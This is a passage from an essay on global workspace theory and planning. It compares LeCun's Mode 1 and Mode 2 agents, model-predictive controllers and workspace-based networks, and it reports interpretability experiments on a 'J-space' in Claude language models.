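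The evidence for this division is fairly thin. In one simulation, a LIDA agent had to press a button once it became conscious of a light turning green, and its average cycle took 283 milliseconds. The researchers had set the duration of each phase from studies of the brain, so the result shows that a broadcast can fit into a human reaction time. It doesn't show that people need a broadcast to react, because the researchers could have given similar timings to an agent that skipped it. When the team wrote the tutorial, they had designed the automatized mode but not implemented it.

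### Does anyone decide consciously?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends LIDA's point about unconscious selection to all human decisions. In an interview with Scientific American, he says he concluded that the idea of conscious thought is an error by working through the implications of two theories of consciousness, one of which is global workspace theory. He thinks that only sensory material, including mental images and inner speech, can enter the workspace, and that goals, intentions and decisions never do.

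On this view, deliberate thinking is a cycle. A person imagines an action or silently says a sentence, and the workspace broadcasts it. Automatic systems then evaluate it and respond with a feeling, a memory or another sentence, which the workspace may broadcast in turn. Shanahan's robot goes through a crude version of this cycle when the image of the red cylinder activates its "punish" neurons.

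The blog post *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)* applies the account to the selection task, a puzzle with four cards. Jane remembers that she once took a logic course and asks herself what it taught her. The question sets off a search of her memory, which might produce an image of a truth table or a rule she used to repeat about looking for a case where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Either would let her see that she has to turn over the A and the 7. She is conscious of the sentences and images, but automatic processes find and evaluate them.

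Carruthers (2007), in *The illusion of conscious will*, argues that a driver who says to herself "I'll take the motorway" has not consciously made a decision. In his view, a decision must settle whether the person will act, and leave open at most how to do it. The driver's silent sentence can't settle this by itself. It leads her onto the motorway only if automatic systems interpret it as a commitment and she is motivated to keep it. Carruthers concludes that the real decision happens in those systems.

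This argument depends on what Carruthers describes as an a priori claim about the concept of a will, so an experiment could hardly settle the matter. One could reply that people often abandon decisions, and that these were still decisions when they made them. One could also count everything from the silent sentence to the commitment as a single, partly conscious decision. In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd contends that Carruthers fails to establish his conclusion.

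Even if Carruthers is right, the driver is conscious of the motorway and the other route when she compares them. His argument counts against the claim that whatever is deliberate is conscious, but only if that claim covers the act of deciding as well as the options.

### Automatic steps joined by working memory

Kaj Sotala's forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* gives a similar account. His example, 17 × 24, is much like Dehaene and Naccache's 32 × 47, but he stresses the role of working memory. A person has to remember the result of 10 × 24 while working out 7 × 24, and also has to remember the original problem to know what is left to do.

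Sotala argues that deliberate thinking needs a working memory and some learned rules for using its contents, but that automatic processes carry out most of the processing. He tests the idea on the first ten examples of System 2 in Kahneman's book. To count how often the letter "a" appears on a page, for instance, a person recognises each "a" automatically and adds one to a number in working memory. These analyses are plausible, but they rely heavily on introspection. Sotala says he is unsure what happens when someone searches their memory to identify a strange sound.

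Like Evans and Stanovich, Sotala doesn't define deliberate thinking by consciousness. He also thinks unconscious rules determine what becomes conscious, and that the feeling of choosing one's own thoughts is an interpretation added afterwards. This is close to Carruthers's view, but Sotala puts more weight on the learned rules, which can be wrong. Someone could learn to replace "4" with "5" whenever they thought of 2 + 2, and following that rule would still be deliberate thinking.

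Conway-Smith and West, in *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, doubt that working memory can separate the two kinds of thinking. The Common Model summarizes what many computer models of the mind agree on. In it, skills consist of if-then rules that each respond to something in working memory, so even a quick, automatic response uses working memory. A problem such as 17 × 16 just requires using more rules and retrieving more facts.

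This disagreement is partly about the term "working memory," which in the Common Model covers any temporary store that a rule can read. Psychologists usually mean something narrower. But Conway-Smith and West note that information can be in working memory without the person consciously accessing it. If so, giving a machine a working memory doesn't necessarily give it a workspace.

### Learning which step comes next

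Sotala's account leaves open how a system learns to put automatic steps in the right order. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, trained a small network to do this for addition. Its input module reads a digit, its increment module adds one, and its output module gives the answer. The modules exchange information through a workspace.

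A fourth component, the router, controls a gate for each module. To add 3 to the digit 2, it should go through these steps:

| Step | Gate the router opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | The workspace holds 2 |
| 2 | Increment | The workspace holds 3 |
| 3 | Increment | The workspace holds 4 |
| 4 | Increment | The workspace holds 5 |
| 5 | Output | The network answers 5 |

Adding `n` takes `n + 2` steps, and totals wrap around to 0 after 9. The router wasn't given this sequence but learned it from a training signal that measured how close the network's answers were to the correct ones over 20 time steps. This signal also rewarded early answers.

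In the simplest version, the researchers built the increment module by hand, and the network got every sum right. In a harder version, the network had to read pictures of handwritten digits and learn how to increment. The researchers first trained the increment module while supplying the correct order of steps, then let the router learn the order on its own. The network reached 90.0% accuracy in this version. It often kept incrementing after it had answered, which filled the workspace with meaningless patterns, but these did no harm because the router didn't send them to the output.

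Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then left some values of `n` out of the training and tested the simple version on them. They compared it with an LSTM, a standard network that carries information forward from one step to the next, and a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. The workspace network had fewer parameters but did significantly better in every test except one, in which the networks trained on adding 1 to 7 and then had to add 8. The LSTM and the transformer got worse as `n` moved further beyond the values they had trained on.

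The networks also seemed to solve the sums differently. The workspace network took longer to become confident when it had more to add, like a child counting up one by one. The internal states of the other two networks hardly changed over time, which suggests that they recalled the answer directly. Children tend to move from counting to remembering answers.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the workspace network started with a perfect module for adding one and the others had to learn everything from examples. They were also small networks trained only on this task, so the result is weak evidence about what large language models can do. But it does show that a network can learn when to use an operation it already has, and then use it more times in a row than it did in training.

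But the network doesn't plan. The router receives only the number to add, not the contents of the workspace, so it couldn't correct a wrong step. It doesn't compare alternatives or predict where they would lead. In LeCun's terms, the router is a Mode 1 policy whose actions are internal. Passing results through a workspace in sequence is therefore not enough for Mode 2, even though the paper describes the process as similar to System 2.

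Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, suggest how such a chain could become faster with practice. They imagine a memory module that records each broadcast in order. When the first content of a familiar sequence reappears, the module can recall the third directly, so the system reaches it in two cycles instead of three. A skill learned this way would need fewer broadcasts but would still use the workspace, whereas LeCun's compiled policy replaces the whole search with one pass.

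### A planner with no workspace

Dehaene and Changeux's 1997 network can plan without a workspace. It solves the Tower of London, a puzzle that involves moving beads between pegs to match a goal arrangement. One part of the network has separate levels for plans, operations and single gestures. Another evaluates the plan's progress and sends back an internal reward signal, which can lead the network to change the plan. When the modellers damaged the network, it made errors like those of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex.

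The network connects its two parts through dedicated pathways and has no common store that broadcasts its contents to every process. The later Stroop model had a workspace but didn't plan. In Shanahan's design, planning depends on the workspace.

In the table below, "conscious" means only that a workspace broadcasts the content, or that the person has access to it.

| Account | Is reacting conscious? | Is planning conscious? | Mechanism |
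|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan's robot | No, though new images still enter the workspace | Yes, the imagined outcomes are | Imagined outcomes raise or lower the salience of an action until the controller releases it |
| LIDA | Usually the situation is, but not the choice. Alarms and automatized actions need no broadcast | The options and objections are, but not the selection in each cycle | A broadcast activates matching schemes, and LIDA selects one action |
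| Carruthers | What a person reacts to can be, but not the decision | Images and inner speech are, but not the decision | Automatic systems evaluate each broadcast and prompt the next |
| Sotala | The result can be, but usually not the process | Partly | Learned rules pass the results of automatic steps through working memory |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's network | It has no separate reactive mode | It chains steps through a workspace but doesn't plan | A trained router opens one gate after another |
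| Dehaene and Changeux's 1997 network | Not addressed | It plans without a workspace | An evaluation system sends reward signals to a hierarchy of plans and movements |

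## Would planning in Mode 2 count as conscious access?

Dehaene and Changeux's 1997 network planned without a workspace, so workspace theory gives no reason to treat all planning as conscious access. LeCun's agent might still use something like a workspace when it plans. One can check by tracing which modules receive each piece of information during an episode of Mode 2.

### The conditions for a workspace

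Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give four conditions that a system must meet to be conscious according to workspace theory:

1. It has modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' outputs compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace. The strength of the outputs and the current state of the workspace both affect which ones win.
3. The workspace maintains these contents and works on them, for instance by making them consistent with one another.
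4. It broadcasts the results to sufficiently many modules.

They count a content as conscious if the workspace of such a system is processing it. They are concerned with experience as well as access, but their conditions can be used to test for access alone.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached their list partly by criticising one that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published in 2023. The earlier list requires a workspace of limited capacity and broadcast to every module, and they find both requirements too strict. They argue that a person would not stop being conscious if their working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, or if they gained a module that sent information to the workspace but received none. They still require a bottleneck at the entrance, which limits what can enter the workspace at any moment but not how much it can hold.

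The 2023 list also treats agency separately from the workspace. A system shows agency if it learns from feedback to choose outputs that achieve its goals, especially if it can balance competing goals. Reinforcement learning is arguably enough, so a Mode 1 policy could qualify. Embodiment, another separate item, requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model for perception or for controlling movement, not just for planning. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, searches ahead with such a model but has no body.

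Planning is most relevant to the last of the list's four workspace indicators, the ability to use the workspace to query modules one after another in a complex task. Butlin and Long's later paper with colleagues, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses indicators to adjust confidence that a system is conscious, so meeting one is evidence of consciousness but doesn't prove it.

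### One episode, item by item

Suppose LeCun's agent is driving a car and has to decide whether to turn before or after a cyclist. The table shows, for each item the agent handles, whether the item wins a competition between modules, whether many modules receive it, whether the agent sustains it, and whether the agent could report it. Sustaining an item matters because, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains, workspace theorists think the brain must amplify and sustain information before memory, evaluation and action can all use it. LeCun's design has no speech module, so the last column assumes an engineer has connected one to the short-term memory.

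| Item | Wins a competition between modules? | Reaches many modules? | Held? | Open to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded state (where the car and cyclist are) | No, but perception selects what is relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed actions ("turn now") | No, they compete only with other plans | No, mainly the world model | Until the actor revises them | Not as described |
| Predicted states (the cyclist swerves) | No | Partly, the cost module and the memory | Yes | Yes |
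| Cost | No | Only as a separate correction for each module | Yes | Yes, as a number |
| Successive search steps | No, each replaces the last | No | Not necessarily | Not as described |
| Chosen action (wait) | No, it has the lowest cost of the plans found | No, mainly the motors | Possibly | Possibly |

The encoded state comes closest to being access-conscious because many modules can use it. But that is just as true in Mode 1, so the agent's best candidate for conscious content doesn't depend on planning.

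LeCun also wants the gradient of the cost to flow back through the world model, the actor and perception. Each part receives a different correction, so this isn't broadcast. In the cart example, the gradient was -8 for the first action and -4 for the second, and neither number shows that the cart was still at 0.

The search steps fit conscious access least well, although they are what makes this Mode 2. The cart's planner tried the plan "0.8 and 0.4" before reaching "2 and 0", but it used the earlier plan only to calculate the next one. By contrast, workspace theorists expect people to be conscious of each result they pass from one step of a new problem to the next.

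The short-term memory might itself be the workspace, since several modules can read from it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a similar store in the language agents of Park and colleagues, which are simulated characters in a virtual town. These agents write their observations, beliefs and plans into one long "memory stream" and use it to plan each day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents are probably not conscious according to workspace theory, because everything enters the stream without competing and the agents don't clearly have parallel modules. LeCun doesn't describe any competition to enter his agent's memory either. By contrast, the Conscious Turing Machine, Blum and Blum's formal model of workspace theory, has a short-term memory that holds only one chunk at a time.

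A design with a shared workspace can look a lot like Mode 2. In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026), a generator proposes several thoughts, a critic checks them, and a third component picks a winner. All three read the same shared contents, including whatever the system has just retrieved from long-term memory. If recent winners have been too similar, the system makes the generator more random:

`randomness = base + α × exp(-β × diversity)`

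With `α` at 0.5 and `β` at 1, a diversity of 0 adds 0.5 to the randomness, while a diversity of 2 adds only about 0.07. This should help the agent stop repeating itself. But the critic checks the logic of a thought and doesn't have to predict an action's results. Proposing, evaluating and choosing can therefore happen in a workspace without planning in LeCun's sense.

### The industrial controller

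LeCun writes that the Mode 2 procedure is "essentially" model-predictive control. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used controllers of this kind for decades.

A controller might heat a tank of liquid from 60 degrees to 70. Every minute, it predicts the temperature over the next hour for different sequences of valve settings. For each sequence, it adds up how far the predicted temperatures are from 70. It applies the first setting from the sequence with the lowest total, then measures the temperature again. This procedure has the main parts of a Mode 2 episode, including the replanning.

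The controller is the basis of the strongest argument against equating Mode 2 with conscious access:

1. The controller acts by searching for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, so it is in Mode 2.
2. According to workspace theory, a content is conscious only if it enters a workspace that broadcasts it to many modules.
3. The controller has no such workspace.
4. Therefore, a system can be in Mode 2 without having conscious access to anything.

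The argument shows only that, if workspace theory is right, planning isn't enough for conscious access. Some planners could still be conscious, and another theory of consciousness might count the controller as conscious. The first premise is the easiest to attack, because LeCun's agent has several features that the tank controller lacks.

A Mode 2 agent learns abstract descriptions of the world, but learning doesn't seem sufficient for conscious access. Consider a controller that uses a hand-written equation to make the predictions that determine when it opens a valve. If an engineer replaces the equation with a neural network that has learned to make the same predictions, the valve opens at the same moments, and the predictions still go only to the cost calculation. Learning doesn't seem necessary for consciousness either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a machine that instantly assembles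 an exact copy of a person, and they think the copy would be conscious even though its brain has never been trained. Abstract descriptions could make broadcast easier, since many modules could use the same compact code, but someone would still have to connect the modules.

LeCun's agent also has a single world model engine for all its tasks, which limits how many it can plan for at once. This resembles the limited capacity of a workspace, but sharing one engine doesn't make modules compete to have their contents sent to all the others.

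The configurator provides the best reply. It takes input from all the other modules and adjusts their parameters and attention, so information from the whole agent comes together in one place and affects all of them. But as LeCun describes it, the configurator sends out settings. If the battery is low, it might raise the weight on battery charge and set up the world model to keep track of charging points. Neither adjustment has to carry the information that the battery is low, which a speech module could mention or a memory module could store.

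An engineer could build a configurator that sends such information along with the settings, and could make the modules compete to supply it. There would then be a good case that the agent has a workspace. But since the configurator works in both modes, the agent could have conscious access even when it was only reacting.

### Why planning might still need a workspace

The case for a link is much stronger when the task is new. Suppose an accident has closed the road to the airport. The driver has to work out another route from the time of the flight, the amount of petrol left, what she remembers about an old bridge, and what her passenger has just said about feeling sick. These facts come from different senses and memories, and she hasn't learned to combine them through practice. She has to keep the destination in mind while she looks for each fact, and what she finds determines what she needs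 to know next.

This is almost exactly what the last workspace indicator describes. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) similarly says that broadcast enables complex tasks like planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find four uses for consciousness in Baars's work, all of which would benefit a planner. Consciousness helps people pick out important information, form a consistent picture of the situation, get different modules to work on the same problem, and correct their mistakes.

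A 1979 experiment by Langer and Imber supports a role for conscious access in noticing errors, though the task didn't involve planning. The experimenters gave two groups the same coding task, called one group "Bosses" and the other "Assistants", and told the assistants that they were bad at it. The groups did equally well while they performed the task consciously. Once it had become automatic, the assistants did worse, apparently because they could no longer check their own performance against what they had been told.

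A workspace also reduces the number of connections needed. Ten modules that send information directly to one another need 10 × 9 = 90 one-way connections, but only 20 if they communicate through a workspace (ten in and ten out). For a hundred modules, the numbers are 9,900 and 200.

A workspace is useful because it saves connections, but that doesn't make it necessary. If an engineer knows in advance which facts will matter, she can put them all into the planner's state. The tank controller needs no workspace because somebody has already decided that only the temperature and the valve matter. The trip to the airport is different because nobody has decided in advance that the bridge matters.

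The case for a link therefore applies mainly to setting up a new planning problem. Once the state contains everything relevant, a machine can search through the options as the tank controller does. In LeCun's agent, the configurator sets up the problem, but LeCun doesn't explain how it would determine that information about the bridge was relevant.

### Two agents with the same planner

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how to give the Smallville agents a workspace. They would split the memory stream into three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. At regular intervals, a competition would select the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A central workspace would use these to make plans and send the results back to the modules. By their conditions, the rearranged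 agent would be conscious and the original probably isn't, although the same language model makes the plans in both.

One can make the same comparison with LeCun's planner. Suppose two agents drive identical cars using the same encoder, world model, cost and search method. In the first, the state goes only to the planner, and the chosen action goes only to the motors. The second also has a workspace, where the current situation and the predicted results of the main options compete with signals from the fuel gauge, the microphone and the memory. The workspace sends the winners to every module, including one for speech. On an ordinary journey, both cars would make the same turns.

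Some tests would tell them apart:

| Test | Agent without a workspace | Agent with a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why it waited at the junction | Cannot answer | Can mention the predicted near miss with the cyclist |
| It rejects a route that passes a petrol station, and later runs low on fuel | Has to search for a station again | May remember the station it imagined passing |
| Give it a demanding conversation while it plans | Plans as before | Plans worse, if the planner gets its information through the workspace |
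| Switch off the broadcast but keep the planner's direct inputs | Nothing changes | Still plans, but loses the first two abilities |

The question about the junction is a weak test by itself, because an engineer could add a dedicated connection from the first agent's planner to a speech module, and another for petrol stations. But she couldn't prepare for every possible use of the information, so the best evidence of a workspace would be success at many tasks that nobody had planned for.

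Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, ran an experiment much like the one in the last row of the table. He built small agents that saw a simulated 7 × 7 grid and learned by copying an expert program. They shared the same basic image encoder, and some also had a workspace with four slots. His measures of access collapsed when he removed the whole workspace but stayed at similar levels when he removed only some of the slots. The agents were trained policies that didn't plan, so in LeCun's terms they acted in Mode 1, yet their measured access depended on a workspace.

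The result is less surprising than it sounds. The workspace agent's policy got its information through the workspace, so switching the workspace off would have removed information the policy needed, whatever one thinks about consciousness. Each new item took the first empty slot, or replaced the contents of a fixed slot if all four were full, so items didn't compete for entry. Phua states that the agents aren't conscious and presents them as a way of testing what the mechanisms do.

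He also found that broadcasting made the agent fragile, because noise in the workspace spread to whatever used it. The second car might have the same problem, since a false prediction about the cyclist would reach its memory and speech as well as its planner.

A box labelled "workspace" in a diagram of an agent doesn't show that the agent uses one. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking this in a language model by intervening on the workspace. The two cars would need the same test, because a planner might get everything it needs without using the workspace.

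### How other theories would judge Mode 2

Theories that tie consciousness to simulation are the most favourable to Mode 2. According to Ryota Kanai's information generation theory, people are conscious of what a model in the brain generates, not of raw sensory input. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose brain damage left her unable to report the width or angle of a slot. She could still post a letter through it, but failed if the experimenters removed the slot before she reached for it. On Kanai's theory, she could react to the slot but couldn't generate and maintain a model of it.

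The predicted states in Mode 2 look like good candidates for consciousness on this theory. But the theory holds that ordinary perception comes from the same kind of model, so a person who was only reacting could be conscious too. The theory would also need a way to exclude the tank controller, which simulates temperatures, and the unconscious predictions that guide a reaching hand. A JEPA, LeCun's preferred kind of world model, doesn't recreate what the sensors would detect, so the theory's supporters might not think it generates anything in their sense of the word.

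Juliani and colleagues distinguish simple "preplay", which simulates the future within a limited setting, from mental time travel, in which a person imagines taking part in events in many possible situations. Some researchers think mental time travel is always conscious. A robot arm that predicts its next few movements is doing only preplay.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that a mind arises when a system's model of itself has "counterfactual depth", meaning that it covers what would follow from different actions. A planner that looks further ahead would presumably have more depth. But depth alone can't be enough, because a refinery controller that predicts the next hour would then have a better claim to having a mind than a robot that plans one movement at a time. Friston's account also requires the system to act to maintain its own existence, which LeCun's agent might do to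 some extent if its intrinsic cost included conditions such as low battery or damage.

Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee (2026) set stricter conditions in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*. They tie experience to a world model that is coherent in space, time and cause, belongs to an embodied agent, and works fast enough to guide the agent's actions and learn from them. They think a system without such a model could have a working global workspace but no experience. LeCun's agent would do fairly well by this standard if it controlled a robot quickly enough, but a planner that needs 16 seconds for each movement probably would not.

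On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. An agent can predict the result of turning left without representing that it is predicting, so planning isn't enough here either. When Phua disabled the component an agent used to monitor its own states, for example, the agent did its task about as well as before, but its confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. On some versions of these theories, even content in the workspace can be unconscious.

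Attention schema theory, which resembles the higher-order theories, requires a conscious system to model its own attention. A configurator might have such a model if it learned to predict what the other modules would attend to, but it could run a search without one.

According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on feedback within perception. The loop in Mode 2 is in the planner, and the encoder could still process each camera image in a single forward pass.

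Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure rather than to the program it runs. Its supporters generally think that ordinary digital computers are unlikely to be conscious whatever they compute. On this view, switching an agent on such a computer from Mode 1 to Mode 2 would make no difference to whether it is conscious.

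## Can a system with no separate planner have a workspace?

The two cars in the last section shared a planner, but only one had a workspace. The opposite case would be a system with a workspace and no separate planner. The best candidates are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. They have no separate world model to search, but researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have found something inside them that behaves a lot like a workspace.

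### "No reasoning"

LeCun's lecture slides *World Models* (April 2026) describe two ways to build an agent, System 1 and System 2, which match his Mode 1 and Mode 2. He writes that System 1 has "no reasoning" and cannot predict what an action would do. He classes agents built on language models as System 1 and those of his own company, AMI, as System 2.

This fits the way a language model runs. The model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is a single pass through a trained network, `next token = A(text so far)`, which has the same form as a Mode 1 policy.

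The claim of "no reasoning" is harder to accept. LeCun grants in the same slides that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a person would have to reason to do any of these. He objects that AI systems can't use search to solve a problem the first time they see it.

LeCun could correctly reply that language models get such results by writing out long chains of thought, each token of which still comes from a policy. But an agent that writes down three possible moves, describes where each would lead and picks the best is doing something very like Mode 2 in text, even though it has no separate world model. "No reasoning" is therefore best read as a claim about how the agent is built. We can't tell from exam results what happens within a single pass, just as we couldn't tell a compiled policy from a planner by watching the cart.

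### A lens for unspoken words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix `W` turns the activation into a score for each word the model could output next. The meaning of the numbers in the middle layers is much less clear.

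Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change in an activation would do to the model's later words. The researchers calculated how a slight change at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix `J` for each layer:

- `J = average of (change in the final activation / change in this layer's activation)`
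- `readout = softmax(W × normalise(J × h))`

Here `h` is the activation to be read, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging is important because a change might make "Paris" more likely in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Over a thousand unrelated texts, such accidents mostly cancel out, leaving a general readiness to output the word. This is close to Block's idea of content that is poised for use, since the lens is meant to find words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it does.

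In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither word.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space. About 25 of the word patterns are typically active at once, and they explain no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The rest includes many routine details about the text, such as whether the current number is the first page number in a citation.

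*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tries the lens on Gemma, a small open model with 34 layers. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens, an older method that applies `W` without `J`, didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

### Swapping one content for another

A word that can be read from the model's activations might be only a by-product of computation elsewhere in the model. To test this, the researchers swapped words inside the model. Suppose an activation has a strength of 5 in the "spider" direction and 1 in the "ant" direction. The swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant" in Sonnet 4.5 as it completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its answer changed from 8 to 6.

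On 50 questions of this type, where the model has to work out an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "eight". This is evidence against the objection that swapping the intermediate step changes the answer only because the lens finds directions that affect the model's words. If that objection were right, the "ant" direction might simply contain a little of "6".

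They also located the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%, which dropped to 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

A workspace should also make the same content available for different uses. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. But across 192 trials with several kinds of content, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with small numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may use the wrong direction for them.

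The J-space can also hold a word the model hasn't reached yet. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also determined the word before it. This is a modest form of look-ahead in a system with no separate planner.

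### What survives without the J-space

The best-known experiment used eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named. The researchers swapped the name of the language in the J-space and gave the model several tasks. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
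| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first kinds of question almost every time and had little effect on the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the questions and tasks. The model had the information available when it was only continuing the passage, but didn't use the copy in the J-space.

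A second experiment looked at the count of characters written, which the model has to track to break lines at a regular width. The count did not appear in the J-space while the model was just continuing a text, but it did when someone asked for it. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. The results were similar across 11 passages.

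Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space patterns at every token, across a band of layers, sparing any word the model was about to say. With the heaviest removal:

- Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.
- Multiple-choice knowledge, judging the mood of a text, and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.
- Translation, summaries, sonnets, trivia and decoding a simple cipher fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.

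The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Written text can apparently serve some of the J-space's functions, much as paper spares a person some mental work when multiplying 32 by 47.

These results don't divide neatly into deliberate and automatic tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive removal, but trivia scores fell substantially. *J-Space* also reports that strong removal can make the model's writing incoherent.

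Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an "automatic" process in a language model as one that doesn't need the J-space. This definition would be circular in the way Evans noticed in psychology, because no experiment could then find an automatic process that needed the J-space. The Spanish experiment is more convincing than the removal results, since all its tasks depend on the same fact and most people would sort them into routine and non-routine without knowing the outcome.

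### Tests from human psychology

Dehaene and Naccache saw drafts of the paper and suggested giving Claude the tests that psychologists give people. In one of these, people have to avoid an answer that comes to mind easily, for example by completing "tab" with something other than "table".

In Claude's version, a sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Suppressing "France" in the J-space of the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Suppressing it in the earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country described, but when the model had to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. The model seems to need to represent a word in order to avoid saying it.

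The test used 63 items that the model had already handled well both ways, so its performance had more room to fall than to rise. Shanks raised a similar worry about selecting people by their scores. To check for this, the researchers suppressed a different concept of the same kind, such as another country, and the effect was much smaller.

Their second suggestion was a version of trace conditioning, in which people have to link two events across a gap. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of words in between. A sequence that starts with "violin", for example, always ends with "river". According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing the J-space makes the model worse at predicting the last word when there is a gap, but not when the two words are adjacent.

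They call this very promising, but the comparison with people has a weak point. A person has to keep the tone active in the brain after the sound stops. A language model can look back at any earlier word, so it doesn't have to hold anything across the gap. If the result holds up, the J-space is probably helping the model find or apply the right link rather than keeping fading content active.

They also proposed testing whether the model notices a pattern across a whole sequence, as people do when conscious but not when asleep, but they give no result. On self-monitoring, they mention that "damn" and words for failure appeared in the J-space after the model failed to suppress a thought. This is suggestive at most, since a word about failure could come from a process that doesn't check for errors.

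### Is there ignition?

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown contents entering the J-space in an all-or-none way. The Anthropic team then fed the model blends of two country names, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation roughly followed the blend, so a mixture with 60% of one country lay about 60% of the way towards it. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activation was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. Even with a 50/50 blend, the model usually settled on one country in any given sentence.

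Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a quick move to an all-or-none representation, but they kept the heading saying that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". This seems right. They had asked for a stimulus that grows from faint to strong, like the vowel in noise, to see whether it enters the J-space suddenly. The blends instead tested which of two strong inputs wins, and some country was always present. Activation outside the J-space also became all-or-none, only a little later, so the sharp switch isn't unique to the workspace.

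The limit on capacity is also uncertain. Twenty-five patterns are far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold, but many of them are near-synonyms. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. The model could easily think about two topics at once when asked to, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. When it had to do arithmetic while thinking about fruit, the answer reached the top of the readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it did the arithmetic alone. A second task usually impairs people's performance more than this.

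### "In a reactive mode"

The most important reservation for the comparison with LeCun's modes is that language models lack the brain's loops. Signals in the brain travel back and forth between areas and can keep information active for as long as a person thinks about it, whereas information passes through a language model's layers once, from bottom to top. Dehaene and Naccache therefore write that such models process information only "in a reactive mode". Unlike a resting brain, the models also have no activity of their own between requests.

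They acknowledge that two things partly make up for this. First, successive layers can carry out successive steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, each peaking at a later layer. Second, each token the model writes goes back in as input, which creates a loop through the text. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can take without writing, and writing lets it take more.

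Two leading workspace theorists agree with LeCun that a language model is reactive. They also think that it meets their criterion for global availability, C1, and they consider the J-space useful for "flexible planning". These claims are compatible because "reactive" describes how information moves through the system, not what the system can do with it. A single pass can move information in one direction and still make some of it available to many later operations.

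### A set, a stream or a workspace?

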